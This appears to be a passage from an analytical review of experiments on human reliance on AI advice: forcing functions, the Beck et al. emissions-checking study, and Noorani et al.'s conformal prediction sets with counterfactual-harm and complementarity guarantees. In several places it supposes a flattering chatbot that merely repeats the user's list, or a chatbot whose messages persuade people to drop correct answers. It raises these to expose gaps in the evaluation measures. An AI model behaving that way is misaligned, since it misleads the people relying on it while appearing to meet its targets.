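Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the forcing functions must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, people found the right ingredient in about 72% of those meals if they saw the AI's advice at once, and in about 67% if they had to think first. People who have to answer first, wait, or choose whether to see the advice also have more chances to reject good advice. Forcing functions could still be worthwhile for an accountable person if following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

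Most experiments on AI advice ask people for a first answer in order to measure reliance. If asking also reduces reliance, those experiments probably understate how often people follow wrong advice from a chatbot that answers at once.

The kind of thinking the AI asks for also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people used an AI for writing tasks, such as analysing a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Some participants had to answer questions about the plan before they could judge the draft. One group looked for the plan's assumptions, a second considered what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both.

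Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, and it did not make the task feel more demanding. Doing both exercises was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse. Participants nevertheless thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a designer who went by users' preferences would have picked the less effective exercise.

These results fit with those of He and colleagues, whose participants performed worse when they had to reflect on every document. A general request to reflect takes effort without pointing to anything that might be wrong, whereas an assumption is something specific to check. For example, if a plan for sorting product reviews assumes that every complaint is about a fault in the product, a reader can see that some are about delivery.

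### The experiment with 2,784 people

The largest of these experiments tested what happens when rejecting the AI's answer takes more work than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures in company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a figure above it that was, "according to the AI", the company's emissions for a given year and category. The participant marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the figures themselves, basing the errors on ones a language model had made on the same kind of table.

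They randomly varied three things.

- Some participants who marked a figure as incorrect had to type in the right one, while others only had to mark it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of 75 pence if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right, so marking every suggestion as incorrect would have given 57% accuracy.

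People who had to type in the right figure made fewer corrections than people who only had to mark errors. They accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. This difference was statistically significant in the simple comparison, but it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics.

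Beck and colleagues first summarised this as a reduction in human engagement. In the version published the following year, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) wrote more precisely that people made fewer corrections. The number of corrections is a poor measure of engagement, because someone who checks a table carefully will make no corrections if the AI was right.

The accuracy figures suggest that some people checked more carefully. If the extra work had only made them reluctant to reject suggestions, their accuracy should have fallen, because most of the suggestions were wrong. Instead, the drop in mistaken corrections offset the errors they missed. Someone who has to type in the right figure must first find it, and if the only figure she finds is the AI's, she learns that the suggestion was right. This is only one possible explanation, but it makes the case for removing such steps weaker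 than the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests when it cites the experiment.

The other two changes had no meaningful effect. People treated later suggestions much the same whether the first three had been right or wrong, and the bonus did not make them more accurate. Only one person in ten could win it, and many may already have been trying their best.

Participants' attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. Some had completed a survey on these attitudes a week before the task. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more right answers. Fewer than half of the participants took the survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so the result doesn't show that making people more sceptical would make them more accurate.

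People's ability to catch errors also depended on what they knew. They caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Requiring a correction can make people look at the table again, but it can't teach them those rules.

The task was short, and Beck and colleagues note that typing corrections might become more burdensome over a longer one. The experiment also had no group working without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the AI's help was worth having.

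### Where the effort falls

The experiments differ mainly in who has to make the effort.

| Required effort | Who has to make it | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or clicking (*To Trust or to Think*) | Everyone, or everyone who wants advice | Less often |
| Finding the plan's assumptions (Ghosh and colleagues) | Everyone, before judging the draft | Less often |
| Typing in the right figure (Beck and colleagues) | Only people who reject the advice | More often |

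Accepting an AI's answer becomes the easier option when only people who reject it have extra work. Requiring everyone to think before accepting or rejecting the answer keeps the effort from favouring either choice.

The effect on a self-interested person is easy to calculate. Suppose an error costs her *L* whichever way she makes it, and rejecting the advice takes extra work worth *e*. She does best by accepting advice whenever its chance of being right is above

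1/2 − *e*/(2*L*).

If typing a correction takes the worker judging hotel reviews 15 seconds, it costs her five cents at $12 an hour. If an error costs her 50 cents, she should accept advice that is more than 45% likely to be right. If an error costs her ten cents, the threshold drops to 25%. That is also the threshold for a person who expects three times as much blame for an error made against the advice as for one made by following it.

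An extra fifteen seconds should hardly affect an internist who could lose her job over an error. But on a busy shift, having to get a second signature or phone a supervisor before overriding the system could lead her to accept advice she doubts.

Beck and colleagues suggest another solution, which is to have one group of people mark errors and a different group correct them. The first group then has no reason to avoid finding errors. This could work better for data entry than for diagnosis, because a doctor who rejects a diagnosis usually has to provide another and answer for it.

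As with bonuses, extra effort helps only people who can do something useful with it. In the meal experiment, people without an AI found the right ingredient in about half of the meals the AI got wrong, so participants who stopped to think had a reasonable chance of correcting the AI's mistake.

Requiring effort takes time even when the AI's advice is right. A 30-second wait on each of 100 cases takes 50 minutes. If the AI were wrong in 25 of those cases, and the wait reduced acceptance of wrong advice as much as the forcing functions did in the meal experiment, it would prevent four mistakes. If the AI were wrong in only five cases, the same reduction would prevent fewer than one. The wait might also lead the decision-maker to reject some good advice. Requiring effort only on doubtful cases would save most of the time, but this would need a reliable way to identify which of the AI's answers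 are doubtful.

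## Limiting harm and adding value through the AI's stated uncertainty

A prediction set is a list of candidate answers meant to contain the correct one a stated percentage of the time. A list with one diagnosis suggests that the AI is confident, unlike a list with eight. Statisticians call the usual methods for building such lists conformal prediction.

Most of these methods use only the AI's own estimates. Noorani and colleagues also use the person's list of candidates, to limit both counterfactual harm and failures of complementarity. Their algorithm for conversations builds on their earlier one for a single exchange.

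### A single exchange

*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) starts with a person who writes down a set of plausible answers, *H*. An AI then drops some answers and adds others to produce a final set, *C*. The AI must respect two limits, defined in terms of the true answer, *Y*.

- **Counterfactual harm:** when the true answer is on the person's list, the AI may drop it with a probability of at most ε. In symbols, P(*Y* ∉ *C* | *Y* ∈ *H*) ≤ ε.
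- **Complementarity:** when the true answer is missing from the person's list, the AI must add it with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In symbols, P(*Y* ∈ *C* | *Y* ∉ *H*) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user chooses ε and δ. Suppose an internist's list includes the true diagnosis for 60 of 100 patients, with ε set at 5% and δ at 30%. On average, the AI may drop the true diagnosis for at most three of those 60 patients and must add it for at least 28 of the other 40, so the final list includes it for at least 85 of the 100.

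Many lists would satisfy both limits, and Noorani and colleagues look for the ones that are shortest on average. They prove that, to get these lists, the AI should keep a candidate from the person's list if its probability is above one minimum, and add a candidate of its own if its probability is above another. In the invented case below, the minimum is 5% for the internist's candidates and 25% for all others.

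| Diagnosis | AI's probability | On the internist's list | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endocarditis | 35% | no | 25% | added |
| Tuberculosis | 30% | no | 25% | added |
| Lymphoma | 20% | yes | 5% | kept |
| Sarcoidosis | 12% | no | 25% | left out |
| Drug reaction | 3% | yes | 5% | dropped |

The recipe works because every candidate takes up one place on the list, so it is always best to add the most probable candidate left. The two groups need separate minimums because they count towards different limits. Here the AI keeps lymphoma only because the internist named it, since a 20% probability would otherwise be too low to make the list.

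A hospital could set the minimums from past cases. The algorithm uses a "nonconformity score", which is 1 minus the probability the AI gives a diagnosis, so a minimum probability of 5% is the same as a maximum score of 0.95. Suppose the hospital has records of 99 patients whose true diagnosis the internist had listed. It would rank the scores of those diagnoses from lowest to highest and use the 95th as the maximum. For the next such patient, the chance of dropping the right diagnosis is at most 5%. The hospital would set the threshold for adding candidates in the same way, using the patients whose diagnosis she missed.

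This calibration is valid only if the new patients are like the old ones, and Noorani and colleagues expect that to change as people adapt to the AI. An internist who notices that the AI is good at identifying infections may stop listing them herself. The thresholds would then be based on her old lists, which included infections.

In one test, the researchers used synthetic patient records, and the most likely diagnosis from a rule-based program stood in for the doctor's list. The AI could drop a right diagnosis 2% of the time and had to supply 70% of the missed ones. (The paper labels the second figure as an error limit, but its results only fit if 70% is the share supplied.)

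| Whose list | Contains the true diagnosis | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in doctor | 71% | 1.00 |
| Stand-in doctor and GPT-5 | 91% | 1.59 |
| GPT-5 alone | 91% | 1.76 |
| Stand-in doctor and GPT-4o | 90% | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o alone | 88% | 4.64 |

Combining the doctor's input with the AI's gave shorter lists than the AI alone, at about the same coverage. The doctor's input shortened the lists more when the model was weaker. Nobody used the lists to make a decision, so these figures describe only the lists.

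### Several rounds

In a conversation, the AI's first list influences the person's second list. Past cases can't show how the person will respond to new lists, so Noorani and colleagues adjust the thresholds as they go instead of calibrating them in advance. Problems arrive one at a time, and each follows the same steps.

1. The person gives a list of candidates and a written message.
2. The AI replies with its own list and message.
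3. They repeat this until the person chooses to stop.
4. The algorithm learns the true answer and adjusts its thresholds for the next problem.

The algorithm controls only the AI's lists. A language model writes the messages, which can contain questions, arguments or anything else.

Over several rounds, it is no longer obvious what counts as the person "having" the right answer, so the user has to choose a rule. Suppose a patient has endocarditis, and the internist lists lymphoma and tuberculosis in round 1, endocarditis and lymphoma in rounds 2 and 3, and lymphoma and tuberculosis again in round 4. The table shows how four possible rules would apply to this case.

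| Rule | Rounds in which the AI's list must include endocarditis |
|---|---|
| Harm: she lists it now | 2 and 3 |
| Harm: she lists it now and listed it in the previous round | 3 |
| Harm: she has listed it at least once so far | 2, 3 and 4 |
| Complementarity: this is the last round and she doesn't list it | 4 |

The problem counts as one violation of that rule if the AI leaves endocarditis off its list in any required round, no matter how many times it does so. A longer conversation therefore gives the AI more chances to violate the rule.

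Noorani and colleagues used the harm rule in the first row and the complementarity rule in the last row in their experiments. The harm rule in the third row would protect the internist better if the chatbot's messages had persuaded her to drop endocarditis after round 3. It would also keep more candidates on the AI's list, including wrong ones she had good reason to abandon.

### The two thresholds

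The algorithm uses a threshold τ for candidates that the harm rule covers and λ for candidates that the complementarity rule covers. If both rules cover a candidate, its threshold is τ + λ. A candidate goes on the AI's list if its nonconformity score is no higher than its threshold.

Both thresholds stay fixed during a conversation, but the AI's list can still change. With the minimums of 5% and 25% from the earlier table, the AI's first list contains endocarditis, tuberculosis and lymphoma. The internist then mentions the tooth extraction and adds endocarditis to her own list, which already includes lymphoma. If the AI's probability for tuberculosis falls to 10%, its second list contains only endocarditis and lymphoma.

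The algorithm has no information about which round will be the last, so it treats every round as the last and applies the complementarity threshold from the start. This can make early lists longer than the rule requires. The algorithm also can't use a rule that depends on what happens later. For example, no algorithm could protect every diagnosis the internist will list later, because those diagnoses can't be identified in advance.

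After each problem, the algorithm updates the harm threshold:

new τ = max{0, τ + η(*E* − ε)}.

Here *E* is 1 if the problem contained a harm violation and 0 if it didn't, and η is a step size that the designer chooses. The complementarity threshold follows the same formula, except that *E* records complementarity violations and δ replaces ε.

Suppose the target ε is 0.05 and the step size is 0.1. A violation raises τ by 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095, and a problem without one lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. One violation therefore offsets 19 clean problems. If τ starts at 0.80, the AI keeps any of the internist's candidates to which it assigns a probability of at least 20%. After one violation it keeps those at 10.5% or more, and after 19 clean problems the cutoff is back at 20%. The threshold stays steady in the long run only if one problem in 20 contains a violation, which is the target rate.

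### Why the error rate stays bounded

Noorani and colleagues prove that after *T* problems, the share with a harm violation is at most

ε + (1 + η)/(η*T*).

The proof has three steps.

1. The threshold keeps a running account of violations. Each problem changes it by at least η(*E* − ε), and it starts at zero. After *T* problems it is therefore at least η times the number of violations in excess of ε*T*.
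2. The threshold can't rise above 1 + η. Nonconformity scores run from 0 to 1, so once the threshold reaches 1, the AI's list includes every candidate that the harm rule covers. No violation is then possible, and the threshold can only fall. From below 1, a single step raises it by less than η.
3. An account that can't exceed 1 + η can't record many excess violations. Dividing by η gives at most (1 + η)/η of them, however many problems there are.

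With a step size of 0.1, that allowance is 11 violations, which matters a good deal at first but hardly at all after thousands of problems.

| Problems so far | Most violations allowed | As a share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 100 | 16 | 16% |
| 330 | 27 | 8.3% |
| 1,100 | 66 | 6.0% |
| 11,000 | 561 | 5.1% |

Each version of the algorithm handled about 330 problems in the researchers' crowd study. With that many problems, the bound is still well above the 5% target.

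Most of the allowance is for violations at the start. With τ at zero, the AI keeps only candidates it considers certain, so it will drop nearly every right answer until enough violations have raised τ. A hospital wouldn't want to expose its first patients to these errors. By the same proof, starting τ at 0.9 would reduce the allowance from 11 violations to two, but the lists would be longer at first.

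A larger step size also reduces the allowance. With a step of 1, the allowance is only two violations, but each one raises the threshold by 0.95, so the AI may go from dropping most of the internist's candidates to keeping almost all of them. With a step of 0.01, the lists change smoothly, but the allowance is 101 violations. Noorani and colleagues don't say which step size they used in their experiments.

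The method comes from Gibbs and Candès's *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), which used a similar update for ordinary prediction sets and also relied on a threshold that stays within fixed limits. Noorani and colleagues extend it to two kinds of error at once, with rules that depend on what the person has said.

### The person as a black box

The proof does not depend on how the person behaves, so the bound holds even if she is tired, stubborn, guessing or inconsistent from week to week. It also holds if the AI's probabilities are poor.

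Noorani and colleagues argue that this is the right way to treat people, because designers can't control them and the available models of them rest on strong assumptions, such as that people update their beliefs exactly. Unlike the agreement protocols, this algorithm doesn't need the person to be calibrated. People also change in response to the AI, so a model of their behaviour that was accurate when the system was installed might become inaccurate.

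The earlier experiments support this caution. People used advice so differently that any guarantee that assumed they all used it the same way would fail for many of them.

But a guarantee that assumes nothing about the person can't ensure that she continues when another round would help, or that she decides well. An internist can see the correct diagnosis, endocarditis, on the AI's list and still sign off on lymphoma, and the guarantee would hold.

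The theorem also doesn't cover the chatbot's messages. A chatbot could keep lymphoma on its list while arguing at length that the patient can't possibly have it. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot's arguments alone often persuaded people to give up right answers. In a summary for general readers on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Noorani and colleagues write that the AI "should never push a person to abandon a correct judgment". The theorem guarantees less than this, because it applies only to the lists and allows violations at a rate the user chooses.

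To update its thresholds, the algorithm has to count how often the AI dropped a right answer and how often it failed to supply one. A hospital could show its doctors both counts as a record of the AI's reliability, but nobody has tested whether this would lead people to engage with the AI again.

### What the average leaves out

The bound in the multi-round version averages over all problems, including those in which the person never had the right answer and the AI had no right answer to drop. If the internist has the right answer in 60% of cases, a long-run average of 0.05 allows the AI to drop it in 0.05/0.60, or 8.3%, of those cases. Over the first 330 patients, when the extra allowance still matters, the AI can drop it in up to 27 of the 198 cases where she has it, or about 14%.

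The gap grows as the person gets worse at the task. If she has the right answer in only 5% of cases, the AI can remove it every time and still meet the target. Likewise, if she misses the right answer in 40% of cases and δ is 0.50, the AI can meet the complementarity target without ever supplying it.

The single-exchange algorithm from Noorani and colleagues doesn't have this weakness. When cases arrive one by one, it changes the harm threshold only after cases where the person had the right answer, and the complementarity threshold only after cases where the person missed it, so its guarantee averages over the relevant cases. The multi-round version lowers the harm threshold after every case without a violation, even if the internist had no right answer for the AI to drop.

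A designer could probably restore the stronger guarantee by updating each threshold only on problems where its rule applied to the true answer. The three steps of the proof would still work, with *T* counting only those problems. A designer who keeps the published algorithm could instead choose a stricter target. If the internist reliably has the true answer in 60% of cases, a target of 0.03 limits harm to 5% of those cases in the long run.

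Neither change would prevent the violations from falling on the same kind of patient. Suppose the internist always lists the right diagnosis, every 20th patient has endocarditis, and the AI always gives endocarditis a probability of 2%. If τ is 0.80 when an endocarditis patient arrives, the AI drops endocarditis from its list and τ rises to 0.895, which is still too low to keep a candidate at 2%. If the AI makes no mistakes on the next 19 patients, τ is back at 0.80 when the next endocarditis patient arrives. The AI would meet its 5% target exactly while dropping the right diagnosis for every patient with endocarditis.

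Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, point out that a long-run average doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any individual time. They propose measuring how far the chance of covering the truth is from its target at each step and adding up those gaps, so that mistakes in one direction can't cancel mistakes in the other. But to prove that an algorithm does well by this measure, they have to assume that the cases are independent. An internist who changes her lists in response to the AI's earlier ones violates that assumption, so hospitals can't simply switch to the stricter standard.

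The average can also hide differences between people. If 20 doctors share one pair of thresholds and see 50 patients each, the bound allows 61 harm violations among their 1,000 patients. The update prevents long runs of violations, since after 11 in a row the AI has to keep everything on the doctor's list. But if the doctors' patients arrive in mixed order, most of the violations could still fall on one doctor, who would be right to distrust the AI even though it met its target for the hospital as a whole.

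### How useless lists can meet both limits

An AI that only repeats the person's list never commits counterfactual harm, so a flattering chatbot would do very well on this measure. An AI that also adds every other possible diagnosis never fails at complementarity, but the internist learns nothing from its list. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) notes that anyone can control the coverage of prediction sets by always listing every possible answer.

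A list of possible answers can hit its coverage target exactly and still be useless. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) describes a "Trivial Predictor" that ignores the data. For a 95% target, it would list every possible answer 19 times out of 20 and no answers the other time. The paper uses it to check its measures of coverage, and a measure that gives it a perfect score is not enough by itself.

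Noorani and colleagues' algorithm is more useful than this because its lists follow the AI's probabilities. If the AI usually gives the true answer a high probability, the thresholds can stay low and the lists short. The single-exchange version searches for the shortest lists that satisfy both limits, but the theorem for conversations sets no limit on length. With a poor model, violations will continue until the thresholds approach 1, and the lists will then contain nearly every possible answer. The violation rate may look fine by that point, so anyone evaluating such a system should also ask for the average list length.

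The length of a list is also hard to interpret. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that a large set may mean that the model is uncertain or only that the method is inefficient. If the thresholds change over time, the internist may also get eight diagnoses for an ordinary patient because the AI's mistakes on the previous few patients raised the thresholds. If she takes the length as a sign that this patient is unusually difficult, she may order tests he doesn't need.

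Long lists also take time to read, and by the rule for asking another round, each one reduces the value of continuing. An AI that satisfied both limits with long lists could therefore drive away the people the limits were meant to attract.

Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not suit open-ended outputs. A diagnosis comes from a known set of diseases, but a treatment plan or a legal argument can take countless forms, and it is unclear what it would mean for the AI's list to "include" the right one.

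### When the truth arrives late or never

The algorithm needs the true answer to each problem before the next one starts, but an internist may see dozens of patients before the first blood cultures come back.

A delay weakens the guarantee but doesn't remove it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies Gibbs and Candès's update for forecasts whose results arrive a fixed number of steps later. It shows that the delayed algorithm behaves like several separate ones run in turn, each updated only from its own results. With a delay of five steps, the result of case 1 affects case 6, which affects case 11, while case 2 affects case 7.

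The same argument seems to apply to Noorani and colleagues' thresholds. If each diagnosis arrived ten patients late, there would be ten sequences, each allowed 11 extra violations, for a total of 110. After 330 patients, the bound on harm would be 38% rather than 8.3%, and it would take 3,300 patients to bring it down to 8.3%.

El Halabi and Brandt also found that the effect of a delay depends on how long past results stay relevant. A delay of ten patients may matter little if the hospital's cases stay much the same for months, but it matters more if the AI's developer has replaced the model in the meantime.

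Never finding out the true answer is a bigger problem. Most methods that adjust prediction sets over time assume that the true answer becomes known at every step, according to *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), and few studies have looked at what happens otherwise. That paper covers cases where the algorithm learns the true answer only if the prediction set contained it. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* considers an algorithm that must choose, for each case, between giving a prediction set and requesting the true answer, and that learns nothing from a case when it gives a set.

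A hospital would have to decide how to count patients whose diagnosis nobody confirms. If it counts them as free of violations, the thresholds will drift down. For example, if the hospital discovers only half of the cases in which the AI dropped a correct diagnosis, it would record a harm rate of 5% when the real rate is 10%. If it leaves the unconfirmed patients out, the recorded rate is accurate but applies only to patients with confirmed diagnoses. Those left out may include the ones who went home with false reassurance.

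### Harm to the list and harm to the decision

In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) had earlier defined harm by the person's decision instead. In the systems they study, the AI narrows the options to a list, and the person must choose from it. The system causes harm when the person would have chosen correctly alone but chooses wrongly from the list.

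The decision-maker has to choose from the AI's list so that good results don't depend on her knowing when to follow the AI. But if the list leaves out the true answer, she is certain to be wrong.

Nobody can observe the same decision both with and without the list, so Straitouri and colleagues assume that removing wrong answers from a list never turns a right choice into a wrong one. Under this assumption, the list causes harm exactly when it leaves out the right answer and the person would have chosen correctly without it. Researchers can then estimate the harm rate from decisions people made alone, before anyone uses the system.

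That assumption cannot be tested. A weaker assumption, that people are no less likely to be right when given a shorter list that still contains the correct answer, can be tested but gives only a range for the rate of harm. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, people working alone were right in 20 where the list would have left out the correct answer, and wrong in 150 where the list would have included it. The rate of harm could then be anywhere from 2% to 17%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the range was often wide.

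Under the stronger assumption, they can choose a threshold in advance that keeps expected harm below a limit. With 999 past cases and a limit of 1%, they would use the shortest lists that would have caused harm in no more than nine of those cases. This works if past and future cases come from the same fixed population, but that condition can fail when people adapt to the AI.

They tested the method on 32,431 judgements that 145 people made about distorted photographs. Every threshold that left any option off the list caused some harm. The thresholds that gave the highest accuracy exceeded the 1% limit on harm, so a designer who wants to stay within that limit has to accept less accurate decisions overall. The pattern was the same in a larger data set, in which 2,751 people chose from such lists.

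Noorani and colleagues leave the person free to ignore the AI's list, so their count of violations can be higher or lower than the number of decisions harmed. They record a violation if the AI drops endocarditis from its list, even when the internist correctly signs that diagnosis anyway. If the AI keeps endocarditis on its list but she wrongly rejects it because of the AI's message, they record no violation. Straitouri and colleagues measure what the accountable person cares about, but they must assume more about how she behaves.

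The two designs also give the doctor different amounts of control. It would be unfair to hold her responsible for an error if she had to choose from a list that didn't include the right diagnosis. When she can overrule the list, it is fair to ask why she didn't, but the quality of the decision then depends on how she responds to what the AI shows her.

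## Crowdsourcing evidence on decision quality

Limiting the errors in an AI's list of answers matters only if those errors change what people decide. Noorani and colleagues tested whether they do by having 50 people recruited through Prolific count shapes in pictures with an AI's help.

### The shape-counting study

Each picture was a jumble of triangles, squares or stars. A participant saw it for one second and guessed the count of one shape as three consecutive numbers, such as 14, 15 and 16. The AI, one of Google's Gemini models, analysed a copy in which random black and white dots hid much of the detail, and the algorithm turned its estimates into a list of possible counts. The participant then saw the picture again for half a second, looked at the AI's list and made a second guess. The AI replied with a new list, and the participant gave a final answer, again limited to three numbers,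 so nobody could do better by widening the range.

Each participant did this 20 times, for 1,000 trials in all. After every trial, the screen showed the picture, the true count and the whole exchange. Participants were paid $12 an hour, or about $3 for a typical 15-minute session, regardless of how well they counted.

The researchers ran the algorithm in three settings and assigned participants to them in rotation. The limits in the table are shares of all trials.

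| Setting | How often the AI may drop a right count that the person has | How often it may fail to supply one that the person lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 50% |
| B | 30% | 50% |
| C | 5% | 70% |

Everyone in a setting shared the same thresholds, which the algorithm adjusted after each trial, so only one person took part at a time. The error rates settled near their limits even though participants differed in skill and in how much they trusted the AI.

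Some of these limits are very loose. In setting B, the AI failed to supply a missing count in about half of all trials, so people's second guesses must have been wrong at least that often. It also dropped a correct count in about 30% of all trials. If people had the correct count at some point in half of the trials, the AI dropped it in 60% of those. A sensible person who saw the true count after every trial might well have learned to ignore this advisor.

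### When the AI left out the right count

Noorani and colleagues first compared trials within each setting, according to whether the AI had made an error.

| | No error by the AI | AI left out the right count |
|---|---|---|
| Setting A: people who started with the right count and lost it | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Setting B: people who started without the right count and found it | 35.8% | 6.4% |

The 35.3% figure probably comes from very few trials. Setting A had about 330 trials, and a 5% error rate would mean the AI dropped a correct count in about 17 of them. Six out of 17 is 35.3%. If so, the true rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 60%, although a gap this wide is still unlikely to be chance.

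Differences in picture difficulty could explain part of the gap. If a picture contains 45 overlapping triangles, a participant whose first guess includes 45 was probably lucky and may well change it after a second look, whatever the AI shows. The AI is also more likely to leave out the right count, because it sees the same crowded picture through the dots. If a picture contains only six stars, the AI will probably list the right count, and a participant who was wrong at first might have corrected the guess on a second look without the AI's help.

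In an extreme case, picture difficulty could produce the whole gap. Suppose people ignore the AI and abandon a correct count on 2% of easy pictures and 38% of hard ones. If nine in ten AI errors fall on hard pictures, and nine in ten trials without an AI error use easy ones, people will abandon a correct count in 34% of trials with an AI error and 6% of trials without one. The real split is unlikely to be so sharp. The researchers sorted their pictures by difficulty, so they could have compared equally difficult ones, but they don't report doing so.

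People also made limited use of good advice. When the AI in setting B listed a correct count they had missed, they left it out of their final answer almost two-thirds of the time. The list may have been long, and they could choose only three numbers from it.

### Comparing the settings

Comparisons between settings are better evidence of the effects of the AI's errors. Participants were assigned to settings in rotation, although the paper calls the assignment random. They didn't choose their setting, so the groups should still have been similar in skill and seen similar pictures.

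The AI could drop correct answers more often in setting B than in setting A, and participants in B gave up correct counts more often. The AI had to supply missing answers more often in setting A than in setting C, and participants in A recovered more of them. Noorani and colleagues predicted the direction of both differences. They show the differences in charts but don't give their size in the text or report a statistical test.

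The comparisons within settings suggest how large these differences could be. If the AI caused the whole 30-point gap in lost answers, people would lose seven or eight more right answers per 100 trials under a 30% limit than under a 5% limit. By the same reasoning, they would make about six fewer recoveries per 100 trials in setting C than in setting A. Differences of this size would be hard to measure precisely because each setting had only 16 or 17 participants, and 20 trials from one person provide less information than one trial from each of 20 people.

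The study reasonably supports the idea that an AI's omissions lead people to worse answers. It can't show that people counted better with the AI than they would have without it, because everyone had the AI's help. Some of the improvement from the first guess to the last must have come from seeing the picture twice.

### A language model in the clinician's place

The same paper reports a simulated medical test. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a clinician who knew an invented patient's age, sex and first symptoms. DeepSeek's chat model played an advisor that had other findings but not the patient's age or sex. The simulated clinician named two diagnoses, saw the advisor's list and message, and then revised its diagnoses, for up to six rounds.

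Its instructions allowed it to stop only if its likely diagnosis was on the advisor's list and the list was reasonably short. If it doubted that the list contained the true diagnosis, or thought the list was too long to help, it had to continue. The instructions also told it not to repeat its earlier answer stubbornly, and said that the advisor's suggestions rested on evidence it could not see.

The results resembled those of the shape-counting study. The simulated clinician abandoned more correct diagnoses when the advisor was allowed to drop them more often, and recovered more missing diagnoses when the advisor had to supply them more often. But a program told to take the advisor's list seriously will naturally drop diagnoses that are missing from it. The simulation is more useful as a check on the algorithm, which kept its error rates near their limits when conversations varied in length.

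Neither test measured whether people want to continue. The shape counters had exactly two rounds on every picture, and the analysis excluded anyone who didn't finish all 20 trials, so a participant who grew tired of the AI and quit would not appear in the results. The simulated clinician followed a rule the researchers wrote, which treats agreement with the advisor as a reason to stop. Stopping for that reason is risky for a real clinician. Jeong and colleagues also found that language models are poor at predicting when real users leave.

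Neither test measured the effect of accountability either. A wrong count cost nothing, and nobody had to explain one.

### When people choose how much to ask

In another crowdsourced study, *Interaction Configurations and Prompt Guidance in Conversational AI for Question Answering* (Song, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025), participants answered questions about iPhones as if they worked in customer support. They could send an AI as many messages as they liked, or none. A reference document contained the correct answer to each question.

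In a first trial with 12 people, eight ignored the AI in at least one of their four tasks, possibly to save time, since they knew the answer was in the document. Many also didn't know what to ask. About 37% of the AI's replies were unhelpful or meaningless, partly because participants assumed the AI had already seen the question and the document.

For the main study, Song and colleagues gave the AI both texts in advance. They recruited 31 people on Prolific, who each wrote four answers, one in each of these ways:

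- with the document only
- with the document and a chatbot based on GPT-4
- with the chatbot and three buttons that suggested messages, such as asking it to summarise the document or say how it could help
- with the chatbot and a list of key sentences from the document

Another 106 people then compared the answers in pairs without knowing who had written them. The comparison included seven answers that GPT-4 had written alone, one for each question. The researchers turned the judgements into ratings with the Elo system from chess, in which the average is 1500.

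| How the answer was written | Average of all answers | Average of the best seven |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 1592 | 1592 |
| Chatbot with suggested messages | 1525 | 1645 |
| No AI | 1501 | 1617 |
| Chatbot | 1486 | 1639 |
| Chatbot with key sentences | 1467 | 1623 |

Across all answers, GPT-4 alone ranked first. Its lead of 67 points over people with suggested messages means raters would prefer its answer about 60% of the time. However, GPT-4 gave only seven answers, and none of the differences between pairs of groups was statistically significant.

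Song and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the best seven answers in each group. On this measure, people who used the chatbot, with or without suggested messages, scored significantly higher than GPT-4. The comparison is unfair because each group of people had 31 answers to select from, while GPT-4 had only seven. The selection raised each human group's average by 116 to 156 points, and even people without any AI then scored higher than GPT-4. A fair test would have used the best seven of 31 GPT-4 answers.

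The comparison of all answers may have favored GPT-4, because raters checked accuracy against reference documents that the researchers had drafted with GPT-4 and then corrected.

The suggested messages changed what people typed. Participants who had the buttons sent more messages than those who had the key sentences, and they got more useful replies. But their answers were not significantly better than any other group's. The buttons contained requests that the AI handles well, so useful replies were likely whether or not the participant needed them.

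People who edited more wrote better answers (a correlation of 0.40), which the researchers take as a reason to encourage active engagement. But careful writers probably both edit more and write better, so making a careless writer edit more might achieve little.

These exchanges were also short. Participants sent 130 messages while writing 93 answers with the chatbot, or about 1.4 per answer. The study is therefore better evidence of how people start a conversation with an AI than of what keeps them in one.

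### Advice from several AIs

A person can ask a different AI instead of asking the same one again. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 workers on Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Participants used 50 short profiles of real people to predict, depending on their group, whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again.

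Each participant made an initial prediction, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and then made a final prediction. The advisors were decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, and each was right in exactly 70% of cases. GPT-4o put their reasons into ordinary language. Participants' initial predictions were right about 64% of the time.

With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not differ significantly on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

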